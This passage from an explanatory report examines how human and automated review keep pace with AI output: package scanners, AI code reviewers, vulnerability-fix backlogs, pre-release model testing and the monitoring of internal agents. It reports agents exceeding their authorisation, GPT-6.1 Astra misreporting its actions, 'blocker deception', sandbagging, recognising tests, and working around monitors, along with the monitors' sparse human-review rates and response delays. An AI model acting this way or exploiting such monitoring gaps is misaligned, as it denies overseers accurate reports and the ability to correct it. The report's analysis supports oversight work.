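| IntelGuard's error rates, 0.5% harmful | 938 | 62 | 2,949 | 76% |

The last row may overstate false alarms, because the harmless packages in the study were popular ones, which tend to set off scanners more often. It may also understate misses, because IntelGuard draws on more than 8,000 reports of past threats, some of which may describe attacks used in the test.

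Trials on PyPI, the Python registry, produced far fewer false alarms. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) describes a scanner that examined 91,949 packages over 37 days, finding about 2.5 malicious packages and raising two false alarms a day. *MalGuard* (2025) describes a tool that flagged 144 of 64,348 packages. People confirmed 113 as malicious, and most of the other 31 were harmless test demos. One or two people could handle either workload. However, both teams tested their own tools, and neither could count the malware its tool missed, because nobody examined all the unflagged packages. A scanner that flags fewer harmless packages will usually miss more harmful ones.

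The acceptable false-alarm rate depends on how many packages there are to check. *One Detector Fits All* set its scanner to allow a rate of only 0.1% for the registry. For a company that used 1,596 packages, it allowed 10%, and the company's security staff still had little more than one false alarm a day to examine. An organisation that limits what its staff may install can therefore use a more sensitive scanner than a public registry can.

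False alarms are also a major barrier to automatic scanning, according to a survey of people who run package registries cited in *CHASE* (2026). Detection times can range from minutes to years. Socket's scanner flagged the harmful component in the axios attack within six minutes, while a PyPI package described in *CHASE* that stole login credentials stayed in the registry from March 2021 to November 2024 and was downloaded 37,100 times.

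Comparable error rates for app stores are hard to find, and Apple has given none for its review software.

### AI reviewers for AI-written code

Software companies also use automated review on their own code, where most faults are honest mistakes. *RADAR at Meta* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that lines of code per developer at the company rose by 106% in a year, mostly because of AI agents, while reviewers had no more time than before. Meta responded with RADAR, a system that reviewed more than 535,000 code changes and approved over 331,000 of them. The approved changes caused failures in live products at one-fiftieth the rate of changes that people had reviewed.

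RADAR takes the risk of each change into account, so it probably approved the safest ones and left the dangerous ones to human reviewers. The result therefore doesn't mean that RADAR reviews code fifty times better than people do. A fair comparison would randomly assign similar changes to people and RADAR. Even so, if RADAR picks out safe changes reliably, it frees reviewers to spend their time on the others.

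OpenAI has AI review every code change inside the company. ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025) reports that developers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the AI's comments, and that OpenAI had tuned the reviewer to avoid false alarms rather than to find every fault. Trębacz's talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025) reports that more than 80% of developers' reactions were positive. Both figures come from the vendor and cover only the comments the reviewer made, so they don't measure the faults it missed.

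*The Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that four AI reviewers together passed only 41.5% of its tests, although 84% of their comments were useful. Vaughan attributes the gap to AI reviewers looking at different things from people, not to an inability to find real problems. A developer who sees mostly useful comments could easily conclude that the review was complete. Newer models may well do better than those tested by May 2026.

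*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that developers in open-source projects adopted only 16.6% of the code changes that AI reviewers suggested, well below the rate for human suggestions. The AI suggestions they did adopt added more size and complexity to the code than human ones. The 16.6% figure isn't directly comparable to OpenAI's 52.7%, since a developer can act on a comment without using the suggested code. The study also found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of discussion on AI-written code than on human-written code, which probably means more time per review.

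Many AI-written changes may get no human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined about 33,600 changes that AI agents proposed to popular projects. Of these, 84% had either no recorded review or reviews only by other AI agents. Some maintainers may have read the code without leaving a comment, so the true share without human review is probably lower. According to research cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), people who did take part often steered the agent instead of reviewing its code independently.

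### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

A registry can remove a malicious package within minutes of confirming that it is malicious, but someone has to repair a security flaw in a useful program without breaking the program. If automated tools find flaws much faster than before, the bottleneck shifts from finding them to confirming and fixing them.

Anthropic's search for flaws in open-source software is a well-documented example. In April 2026 the company launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its Mythos model to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself, reports flaws to their maintainers and publishes running totals on a dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

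| Stage, as of 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Anthropic's models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed | 629 |

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without the outside check, so the rows are not strict subsets of one another. The biggest drop comes at the first human step, and Anthropic calls human checking "the rate limiting step".

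The security company VulnCheck reviewed the public ledger behind these totals and counted 217 flaws fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers, according to Poireault (2026) in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that the dashboard shows 629 fixes because Anthropic counts every flaw for which the maintainers have released a fix, while VulnCheck counted only ledger entries with the status "fixed". Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells data about software flaws and advertises its products in the post about its review.

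The choice of count affects the trend even more. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports only 15 additional fixes between September and November. But the dashboard total had risen by 208 from the 421 that Garrity reported for VulnCheck in September in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). Repairs were continuing, although they were still far behind discovery.

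In May, the dashboard showed 1,596 reported flaws and 97 fixes, according to a mailing-list post at Openwall (2026). By November, the share of reported flaws with a fix had doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without one had tripled from about 1,500 to 4,460. Maintainers fixed a little over three a day in between. At that pace, they would need almost four years to clear the backlog even if Anthropic sent no more reports. This estimate is rough because fixes lag behind reports and some reports will turn out not to need a fix.

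Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes the company as "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". Its new service sends reports without human review to projects that ask for them. This removes the bottleneck by leaving maintainers to check the reports. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) acknowledges that many projects already have more reports than they can handle, and recommends the service only to projects that are keeping up.

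VulnCheck reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of Anthropic's 34 reports as not being security flaws, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess the other nine. Anthropic's dashboard gives a true-positive rate of 94.2%, but that rate covers only findings that outside firms reviewed. It also includes duplicates and real bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). Curl is carefully maintained, so its results may not be typical of other projects.

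Maintainers can't easily rely on severity ratings from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to decide what to fix first. Among findings rated by both Claude and maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as critical or high severity, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way, according to Garrity. If almost everything is rated as urgent, maintainers still have to read every report to find the serious ones.

Companies with staff to fix their own products can speed up repairs. Anthropic reports that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many fixes as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster. These are Anthropic's examples of its partners' success, but they are plausible because a company can move paid engineers to repair work, which a volunteer project usually can't do.

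AI might also write the repairs. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two mid-2026 models to fix six serious and complicated flaws under a range of conditions. The models seldom removed the whole problem without changing how the program behaved. Some repairs passed their tests but left the cause in place, which a reviewer relying on those tests could miss. Six difficult flaws are a small sample, and stronger models have appeared since. Someone would still have to check the repairs, though, and Naito argues that such follow-up work does not shrink as AI becomes more accurate, because more accepted findings mean more repairs.

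So far the unfixed flaws don't seem to have caused much harm. VulnCheck identified 442 published flaws that it could credit to Anthropic, and knew of attackers exploiting only two. Unpublished flaws are harder to assess, and other people with similar AI tools could find them before the maintainers fix them.

### Does review at machine speed solve the problem?

AI has multiplied the amount of code, but it can also read code quickly, so an optimist could expect review capacity to grow with volume and leave people only a few exceptions to handle. Automated review is at least fast enough for this. At GuardDog's measured pace, six ordinary computers could scan all 200,000 of the invented store's submissions in a day.

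The argument also assumes that the reviewer will catch the author's mistakes. According to Trębacz, OpenAI uses the same model to write code and to review it. The review adds little if the model misses the same mistakes it makes when writing. For example, if it gets a program's purpose wrong, it may write the wrong code and then approve it for the same reason.

The npm study gives a rough measure of how often different tools make the same errors. GuardDog missed 10.1% of the malware and IntelGuard missed 6.2%. If their errors had been unrelated, both tools would have missed the same 0.6% of packages (0.101 × 0.062). They both missed 2.6%, about four times as many. Two other tools in the study relied on identical features of the code and missed almost the same packages, so using both gained nothing.

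Review can still be useful when it relies on a shared model. IntelGuard and a rival called SocketAI used the same AI model in the study, yet IntelGuard caught 94% of the malware and SocketAI 44%. IntelGuard gave the model examples of known malware for comparison, while SocketAI had it recheck its earlier conclusions, which often led it to drop correct ones. (The researchers rebuilt SocketAI from a published description, so the commercial version may do better.) OpenAI similarly lets its reviewer search the whole codebase and run the code. Running a program produces evidence that didn't come from the author's model, and it can expose a mistake that rereading would miss.

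Attackers can also change what they submit. One machine-learning scanner in the npm study caught 87% of the malware from 2021 but only 39% of the malware from 2023. The tool had not changed, but newer malware looked more like ordinary code. IntelGuard stayed above 91% from 2021 onwards, so decline isn't inevitable, but a store can't assume that last year's error rate still holds. About 80% of the malware in the study was not concealed, which the researchers attribute to npm not scanning packages before publication. GitHub's new scan gives attackers a reason to hide their malware better, so future catch rates may be lower than those measured.

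Code-writing AI could pose a similar problem without an outside attacker. Trębacz warns that models may learn to satisfy the checks instead of writing sound code. This is also a concern for companies that monitor AI agents doing internal work.

Finally, the optimistic case depends on people noticing when the software is wrong, and they may not. Trębacz names over-reliance by developers as a risk of OpenAI's system, and Naito cites research showing that people check less when errors are rare and so miss a disproportionate share of them. At the company He and colleagues studied, human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. Those approvals may have been reasonable, but a reviewer who approves whatever the software approves won't catch the changes it wrongly lets through.

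In the invented store, reviewers check only what the scanner flags, so even diligent ones would never see the 50 harmful submissions it missed. A random spot check of 1,000 of the 197,060 unflagged submissions would have a more than 75% chance of containing none of the 50. The store could also add known malware to the queue and count how much the scanner catches, which would show whether it still detects old attacks but not how well it would detect new ones.

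## How long frontier AI models are tested before release

A scanner can clear or block an npm package in about five minutes because it only looks for signs of malice. People who test a frontier model first have to find out what the model can do, which takes from a few days to several months.

Developers usually publish more about what they tested than about how long the testing took. OpenAI's Astra model has an unusually full record of dates, because the company delayed one version in August 2026, withheld the next in September and released a third in November.

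### The steps of a release review

A review usually begins with tests for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into well-defended computers. OpenAI compares the results with thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, its own rules for such risks. On 7 August it told Axios that it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra had critical hacking abilities (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). It then expanded its tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, OpenAI concluded that the model had reached the Critical threshold. With the right tools, Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

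Some of the time went into making new tests. Astra scored 100% on an existing hacking test, but OpenAI was concerned that the model's training data had included some of the material, so its staff built another test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. App reviewers can use much the same checklist for years, but AI testers have to write a harder capability test once a model gets everything right, because the old one is no longer informative.

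Alignment tests measure what a model tends to do, such as whether it keeps to the limits people set and reports honestly on its work. One of OpenAI's tests gives the model an extremely hard task and access to a forbidden shortcut. Its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to take the shortcut in 56% of trials when run without its usual safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI also ran a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model. Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

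The number of trials matters because dangerous behaviour may be rare. If a model oversteps its instructions in one task out of 1,000, testers who run 500 tasks have about a 61% chance of seeing nothing wrong. With 3,000 tasks, the chance falls to 5%. Computers can run thousands of tasks at once, but people have to design realistic ones and work out what unusual results mean, so more machines speed up only part of the review.

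Developers also invite outside testers. OpenAI lists alignment tests of GPT-6 Astra by Britain's AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research, a safety laboratory.

Testers next try to get past the safeguards, which include refusals trained into the model, separate software that screens requests and answers, and monitors that can stop an AI agent in the middle of a task. The developer then repairs the weaknesses they find. OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for Sol.

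The developer makes the final decision on whether to release a model. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, an internal safety group advises, the chief executive or someone they appoint decides, and the board can reverse the decision. OpenAI has since added alignment tests that can block a model even from internal use. Outside testers can warn the company but can't stop a release.

### What testers can do in one week or four

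*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) compares the time outside testers get with the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which treats at least 20 business days, or four working weeks, as appropriate for most evaluations. Testers often get less. The outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had about a week.

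According to Charnock and colleagues, testers who have one to three weeks can usually find only obvious weaknesses. They can try simple prompts, run public benchmarks and reuse methods they already have. They rarely have time to design a new test, adapt an old one, build the software a model needs to perform at its best, or repeat a test that failed for technical reasons. A weak result may then mean that the model lacks a dangerous ability or that the testers failed to bring it out. With four weeks or more, testers have time to develop tests and software, rerun failed tests, and repeat tests often enough to trust the numbers.

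This account is plausible, but it rests on published cases and expert judgement rather than an experiment. Nobody seems to have given one team a week and an equal team four weeks with the same model, then compared what they found. Charnock and colleagues also assume the number of testers stays the same. A larger team could try more prompts in a week, but it couldn't redesign a test before seeing how the first version failed.

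Testers are limited by their access to a model as well as by time. A tester who can only send prompts and read answers may miss abilities that would appear if they could examine the model's inner workings or train it further. Developers worry that such access could expose trade secrets, and longer testing takes up their staff's time.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. At least some outside testers now seem to get longer. SecureBio, an independent group, assessed the biological risks of GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio received access to the model on Monday 26 October, delivered preliminary findings that Friday, received updated versions a week later and sent its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

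| Stage | Model | Time |
|---|---|---|
| First warning of critical hacking ability to OpenAI's judgement that safeguards were sufficient | GPT-6 Astra | 25 days |
| Outside testing | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Less than a week |
| Access to preliminary findings | GPT-6.2 Astra | 5 weekdays |
| Access to final report | GPT-6.2 Astra | 15 weekdays |
| Updated versions to final report | GPT-6.2 Astra | 7 days |
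| Final report to release | GPT-6.2 Astra | 4 days |

The last four rows come from SecureBio. It had 15 weekdays, which Charnock and colleagues consider a short window, but it still found a serious weakness. An early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra, running without its separate biology filters, rarely refused a set of requests that it should have refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused all of them. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so the filters would probably have protected ordinary users.

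SecureBio could spot the weakness quickly because it had already run the same test on earlier models. This fits the claim that short testing windows suit existing methods, but it doesn't show what SecureBio would have found with another week, or with time to develop a test for something new.

OpenAI releases models so often that four-week testing windows are hard to fit in. GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, and two companion models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, followed on 22 September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published on 7 October, is a safety document for updated versions of both. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 26 October, covers another model, GPT-6.1 Terra, and the card for GPT-6.2 followed on 17 November. That averages one new or updated set of models every 19 days, while 20 business days take 28 calendar days. An outside team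 that tested each set for the full period, one after another, would fall further behind with each set.

Several teams can work in parallel, and a small update may need less testing. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the lightest form of access might be enough for minor updates. Even so, there are already enough frontier releases to strain reviewers who need a month for each, though far fewer than in an app store.

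More testing time also helps less if a model recognises a test and behaves differently. OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before answering. When OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to underperform deliberately in tests, the model could do so undetected. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was in a test. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading over time, so he reads similar scores for successive models as a sign of decline. That inference may go too far, since OpenAI also writes harder tests.

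### When the tested model isn't the released one

While outsiders test a model, its developer may still be training it, may retrain it to fix problems they find, or may change its instructions, tools or filters. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model can change so much during a 20-day window that the test results no longer describe the version users get. Testers can avoid this by waiting for the final version, but they may then have only a few days to test it.

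How much a change to the model matters depends on the test. If later training makes a model better at biology, an earlier capability result will be too low. If the developer adds tools, the same model may manage tasks it failed before. A change can also make refusals stronger or weaker. The developer could freeze the model until the tests are over, which delays the release, or rerun any tests the change might affect, using the final version.

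SecureBio's assessment came close to the second option. All the variants shared the same underlying model and differed in their safeguards, so SecureBio didn't have to measure the model's knowledge of biology from scratch each time. It had a week to examine the updated safeguards. This arrangement works only if the developer tells testers exactly what has changed, and it would have been much weaker if OpenAI had also retrained the model to change its abilities that week.

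Products keep changing after release. On 29 September, 26 days after launching GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added an appendix to the model's safety card covering "dots", always-on agents that use the model. An agent that runs unattended for days has more chances to do damage than a chatbot that answers one question, even if both use the same model.

GPT-6 Astra also went on sale before OpenAI had finished its documentation. A smaller group of organisations was to get the model first, and paying customers within days of the launch on 3 September, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). On 9 September OpenAI expanded the account of its alignment tests' limits in the model's system card, adding that the absence of failures did not establish that the model was reliable in other settings. On 22 September it corrected the model's scores on a health test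 that it had set up wrongly and added results from updated versions of some alignment tests.

None of these changes shows that Astra was unsafe to release. The first concerned how to interpret the results, and the health test had nothing to do with hacking. But another week of checking might have caught the wrongly configured test. Customers had been using the model for more than two weeks before OpenAI corrected the figures, so anyone who used the original card to decide whether to use Astra for health questions had the wrong numbers.

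### OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). People expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at finishing tasks without human help. On 28 September the company announced that it was holding the model back.

Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two internal tests. One measured whether it stayed within the scope of what people had authorised, and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done. These faults are worse together. If an agent exceeds its permissions and reports it, someone can undo the damage, but if it leaves the action out of its report, the user may never find out.

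Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company's delayed model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent, which helps an agent get past technical obstacles but is dangerous when the obstacle is a limit on what it may do. Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and "avoiding laziness" (Kobie, 2026, *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*). A developer can make an agent safer by having it give up sooner, but customers will then find it less useful.

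The case is a good reason to test every version. The change from 6 to 6.1 looks small, and four weeks earlier OpenAI had described GPT-6 Astra as its most aligned model to date. If OpenAI had assumed the next version would behave at least as well, it would have released a model that was worse in two important ways.

In this case, releases did not outpace review, because researchers raised their concerns before the model reached the public and OpenAI acted on them. OpenAI has not published the scores or said what level would have been good enough. Beaumont's report for the Associated Press called the decision a delay, while other news reports, including Gangwar's, called it a cancellation. The next Astra model that OpenAI released was GPT-6.2.

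### The pauses in training

OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models a week before it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. It had just disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions, including by entering government websites without authorisation. According to Beaumont, the company promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". It set no date, and OpenAI itself would judge when it had met that condition.

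OpenAI had already paused some advanced training for two weeks earlier in the year to improve its security and monitoring. That pause followed an incident in which its agents compromised systems at the AI company Hugging Face during a hacking test. OpenAI held back certain larger training runs for longer and restarted the main one on 28 August, less than a month before it paused again.

Pausing training and withholding a release address different problems. Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra protected customers from a model that already existed, but it did not reduce the risk of a model causing harm during training or testing, as had happened at Hugging Face. Pausing training reduces that risk and also slows the arrival of new versions, which gives reviewers a chance to catch up. It doesn't stop a company from releasing models it has already trained, and OpenAI continued to publish safety documents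 for other models in October.

### What a voluntary gate can and can't do

OpenAI called off the release of a major product the day before its annual developer conference, while preparing to sell shares to the public. A company that only pretended to test its models would probably not have done that. The episode shows that a developer's own review can stop a release, at least when its tests produce a clear result.

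By late September OpenAI was under heavy pressure over its agents' behaviour, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement. The company may have applied a fixed standard, or it may have been more cautious than usual because so many people were watching. Outsiders can't tell which without seeing the standard and the scores.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days later. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's summary, according to which GPT-6.2 Astra and its companion GPT-6.2 Sol performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate section on this behaviour, which it calls "blocker deception". OpenAI had withheld GPT-6.1 partly because that model reported its actions less accurately than GPT-6 Astra, but then released a model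 that was also worse than GPT-6 Astra at one kind of honest reporting.

There may be a good explanation. Failing to mention an obstacle is less serious than concealing an unauthorised action, and GPT-6.2, unlike GPT-6.1, seems not to have exceeded its authority. The decline may also have been smaller. But OpenAI judged both models itself and did not publish its standard, which makes it harder to believe that the standard stayed the same.

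In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez, who leads an AI governance group at Oxford, welcomed the September decision but argued that such choices should not depend only on a company's voluntary process. He also warned that training a model to do better on the tests where a problem appeared may leave the cause in place. Andrea Baronchelli, a complexity scientist at City St George's, University of London, compared GPT-6.1 Astra to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, and found it peculiar that anyone would debate releasing it. He conceded that the published information doesn't show how likely the model was to cause harm.

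The comparison with cars is fair in principle, but Jain's trade-off has no agreed limit like the set distance within which brakes must stop a car. Two honest companies could therefore test the same model and reach opposite decisions. Companies already disagree in public. In August, OpenAI announced a pause in some of its work on models, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were strong enough for it to continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both may have been right about their own models. But a company that stops while its rival continues loses time and perhaps customers, and a voluntary gate does not spread that loss between them.

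More outside testing would help. Huo (2026) reports in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI are both expanding their work with independent evaluators, although doubts remain about the science and about how independent the evaluators are. An outside team with the right test could have confirmed that GPT-6.2 stayed within its authority, but the team couldn't have stopped the release if it had found otherwise.

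### Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to the organisations in Project Glasswing, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. This exposed far fewer people than a public launch would have. Developers had held back models before. Kobie notes that OpenAI declined to release one of its early GPT models in 2019 because it considered the model too dangerous.

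Restricting access works best when the main danger is misuse. Anthropic could check who the customers were, and a software company has good reason to look for flaws in its own products. Restricting access would have been a poor remedy for the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra, because an agent can exceed its instructions even when the customer is honest.

The danger Anthropic cited was at least partly real. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) reviewed the public evidence and found that the model's ability to exploit flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was less clear. Anthropic again judged its own model, but this time outsiders had enough evidence to check part of its reasoning afterwards.

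The restriction lasted about two months for models of this class. On 9 June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, June 2026). The delay gave Anthropic time to prepare those safeguards and gave software makers a head start on repairs. But as of May, open-source maintainers had fixed few of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them, so when a model of the same class reached the public, the safeguards were the main protection against attackers exploiting the remaining flaws.

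## AI agents working inside the companies that build them

By late February 2026, most Anthropic staff could use an early version of Mythos Preview. That was more than a month before the organisations in Project Glasswing got the model and more than three months before the public got Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class. The February date comes from a chart that Brinton reproduces in *If it's not safe for the public*. The chart is by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

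AI companies now use agents extensively in their own work. In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time, according to company figures that Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research compiled in November. OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 agent workdays for every human workday.

### What a gate on public release misses

METR argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that a model can do harm before its public release. An agent may misuse the access its work requires, or an employee may misuse the agent. Thieves could also steal the model's weights, the numbers produced by training and needed to run it. METR accepted that tests before release prevent many harms, but wanted developers to test earlier and to forecast a model's abilities before training it.

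Internal use can also undermine the later review. Pistillo and colleagues report that AI agents produce data and test environments for evaluating other models, and summarise, filter and analyse the results. Suppose a new model spends six weeks on such work before anyone finds that it misreports what it has done, one of the faults that led OpenAI to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra. Blocking the release would keep the model from customers, but staff would still have to work out which tests and results it had affected. In the worst case, a model would help to train a successor with the same faults and write the tests that the successor passes. Pistillo and colleagues present this as a risk and cite no case in which it has happened.

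Holding back a public release removes neither danger. The essay *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against such delays unless the developer also delays development and internal use. One of its examples is Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had by then kept from the public for four months. During such a delay, the company can keep building with the new model while customers, journalists and independent researchers, who sometimes find faults the developer missed, still have only the old one.

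Developers have some checks on internal use. Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, has a section on its review before internal deployment, and OpenAI has alignment tests that can keep a model out of internal work. But each company designs its own checks and decides when a model has passed, and outsiders would have trouble noticing if a model were approved too early.

### How far internal models run ahead of public ones

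Brinton compared Anthropic's internal and public models day by day from late February to late September 2026. The internal models led by an average of about 5 points on the capability index charted in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), or 5.4 after allowing for a period when Fable was off the market. A gap in points is hard to convert into months, and this one covers only one company. It may also understate the lead, because METR dated each internal model from the day most employees could use it, and some employees may have had it sooner.

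Outsiders learn about these models late. Anthropic's August report covered an unreleased system known only as Model 2, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, assessed the models Anthropic had on 15 July, sixteen weeks earlier. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models had been low, but it thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. When the review was published, most Anthropic employees had been able to use a newer system, Model 4, for over a month.

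METR had extensive access to private data for this work, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. A lighter review in October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied only on Anthropic's report. Anthropic had the right to veto that review but removed nothing from it.

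### How much of the agents' work people read

With tens of thousands of agents at work, software has to do most of the monitoring. At Anthropic, AI monitors examine transcripts (records of what the agents wrote and did) and flag suspicious ones. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of those.

| Anthropic's most-used internal platform | Transcripts a week | Share that people read |
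|---|---|---|
| Flagged by AI monitors | About 100,000 | 0.05% |
| All transcripts (inferred) | 50 to 100 million | 0.00005% to 0.0001% |

People therefore read about one flagged transcript in 2,000. Anthropic does not publish its total number of transcripts, so Pistillo and colleagues estimated it. Anthropic's monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, so 100,000 flags imply 50 to 100 million transcripts. By that estimate, people read between one in a million and one in two million transcripts.

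Pistillo and colleagues took the figure of 50 from the August Risk Report and the flagging rate from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. For OpenAI they used a company post from March 2026, which implies that between 0.001% and 0.01% of its internal coding transcripts went to further review. That is at least ten times Anthropic's share, but the two figures aren't comparable, because OpenAI's covers only coding work and counts the cases its monitors passed on, while Anthropic's counts the transcripts people read.

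People see more than a millionth of what the agents do. Engineers look at much of what their own agents produce, and the figure of 50 covers one layer of safety monitoring, which examines transcripts afterwards. The Risk Report also lists reviews of code changes and software that blocks some actions as they happen. However, the figures leave out Anthropic's less-used platforms, where monitoring may be weaker.

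AI filters and summarises the flags before people read some of what remains, so the 50 are not a random sample. If each flag took 15 minutes to read, reading all 100,000 would take 25,000 hours a week, or about 625 full-time reviewers, whereas reading 50 would take less than a third of one person's week. If 100 of the 100,000 flags were serious, a random 50 would include none of them in about 95% of weeks.

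Anthropic therefore depends on software to choose the right 50, and it acknowledges that it has not extensively evaluated either the summaries or the human review. The human reviewers may also rely too much on the software's output. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic trial in which, 86% of the time, participants chose the option that their AI agent had secretly been told to favour. That trial concerned research decisions, but a reviewer who starts from an AI summary could be swayed in much the same way.

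Reading so few transcripts would be acceptable if the process missed very little. To measure how much it misses, Pistillo and colleagues propose planting known faults among the agents' transcripts and counting how many get past both the software and the people. American airport security similarly projects images of fake weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays. Apollo has already run tests of this kind on monitoring software from Anthropic and OpenAI, so it has some interest in recommending more of them. But no company has published such a test of its human reviewers. The results would probably slightly overstate how many faults reviewers normally catch, since people may look harder when they suspect a test.

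### Three delays before an agent stops

Even a reviewer who reads the right transcript may read it too late. Pistillo and colleagues divide the response time into three delays: from the agent's action to the flag, from the flag to human review, and from the review to a remedy. The agent may be able to keep working during all three.

OpenAI disclosed the timings for one incident, in which an agent had reached a chatbot outside the company.

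| Delay | Time | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From the action to the flag | Up to 15 minutes | 9% |
| From the flag to the start of human review | 3 minutes | 2% |
| From the start of review to the end of the run | 2.5 hours | 89% |

The monitor and the reviewer both responded quickly, and almost nine tenths of the time passed after a person had started to look. An instant alarm would have saved at most 15 minutes, while halving that last delay would have saved 75. In the axios attack, too, most of the time passed after outsiders had noticed the first harmful version.

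The published timings don't show what took the 2.5 hours. Clearer records might have helped if the reviewer was struggling to understand the transcript. If the reviewer was waiting for permission, the company could let reviewers pause a run without approval. Pistillo and colleagues infer from company documents that staff are supposed to dismiss a flag or pause the agent within 30 minutes, although that target may not have applied at the time. A mistaken pause wastes some computing time, but this is usually much less harmful than letting a misbehaving agent continue, provided that false alarms are reasonably rare.

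The second delay can be much longer at Anthropic, where reviews almost always take place within a week of the transcript, and within a few days when a model is newly deployed. These are checks of stored transcripts, not urgent alerts, so they can't fairly be compared with OpenAI's three minutes. Still, an agent may have finished its task days before anyone reads about it. Companies also have monitors that block actions immediately, but according to Pistillo and colleagues, these generally stop a single action, and the agent can keep looking for another way.

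### A sudden surge of flags

Pistillo and colleagues argue that governments should be able to see how long companies take to respond to flags, because a sudden rise in response times would be a sign that reviewers were overwhelmed. In their example, an incident produces 5,000 flags that each need a human reader. At 50 a week, reviewers would take 100 weeks to read them all, even if no new flags arrived. A company could plausibly speed up in an emergency, they add, though perhaps not by enough.

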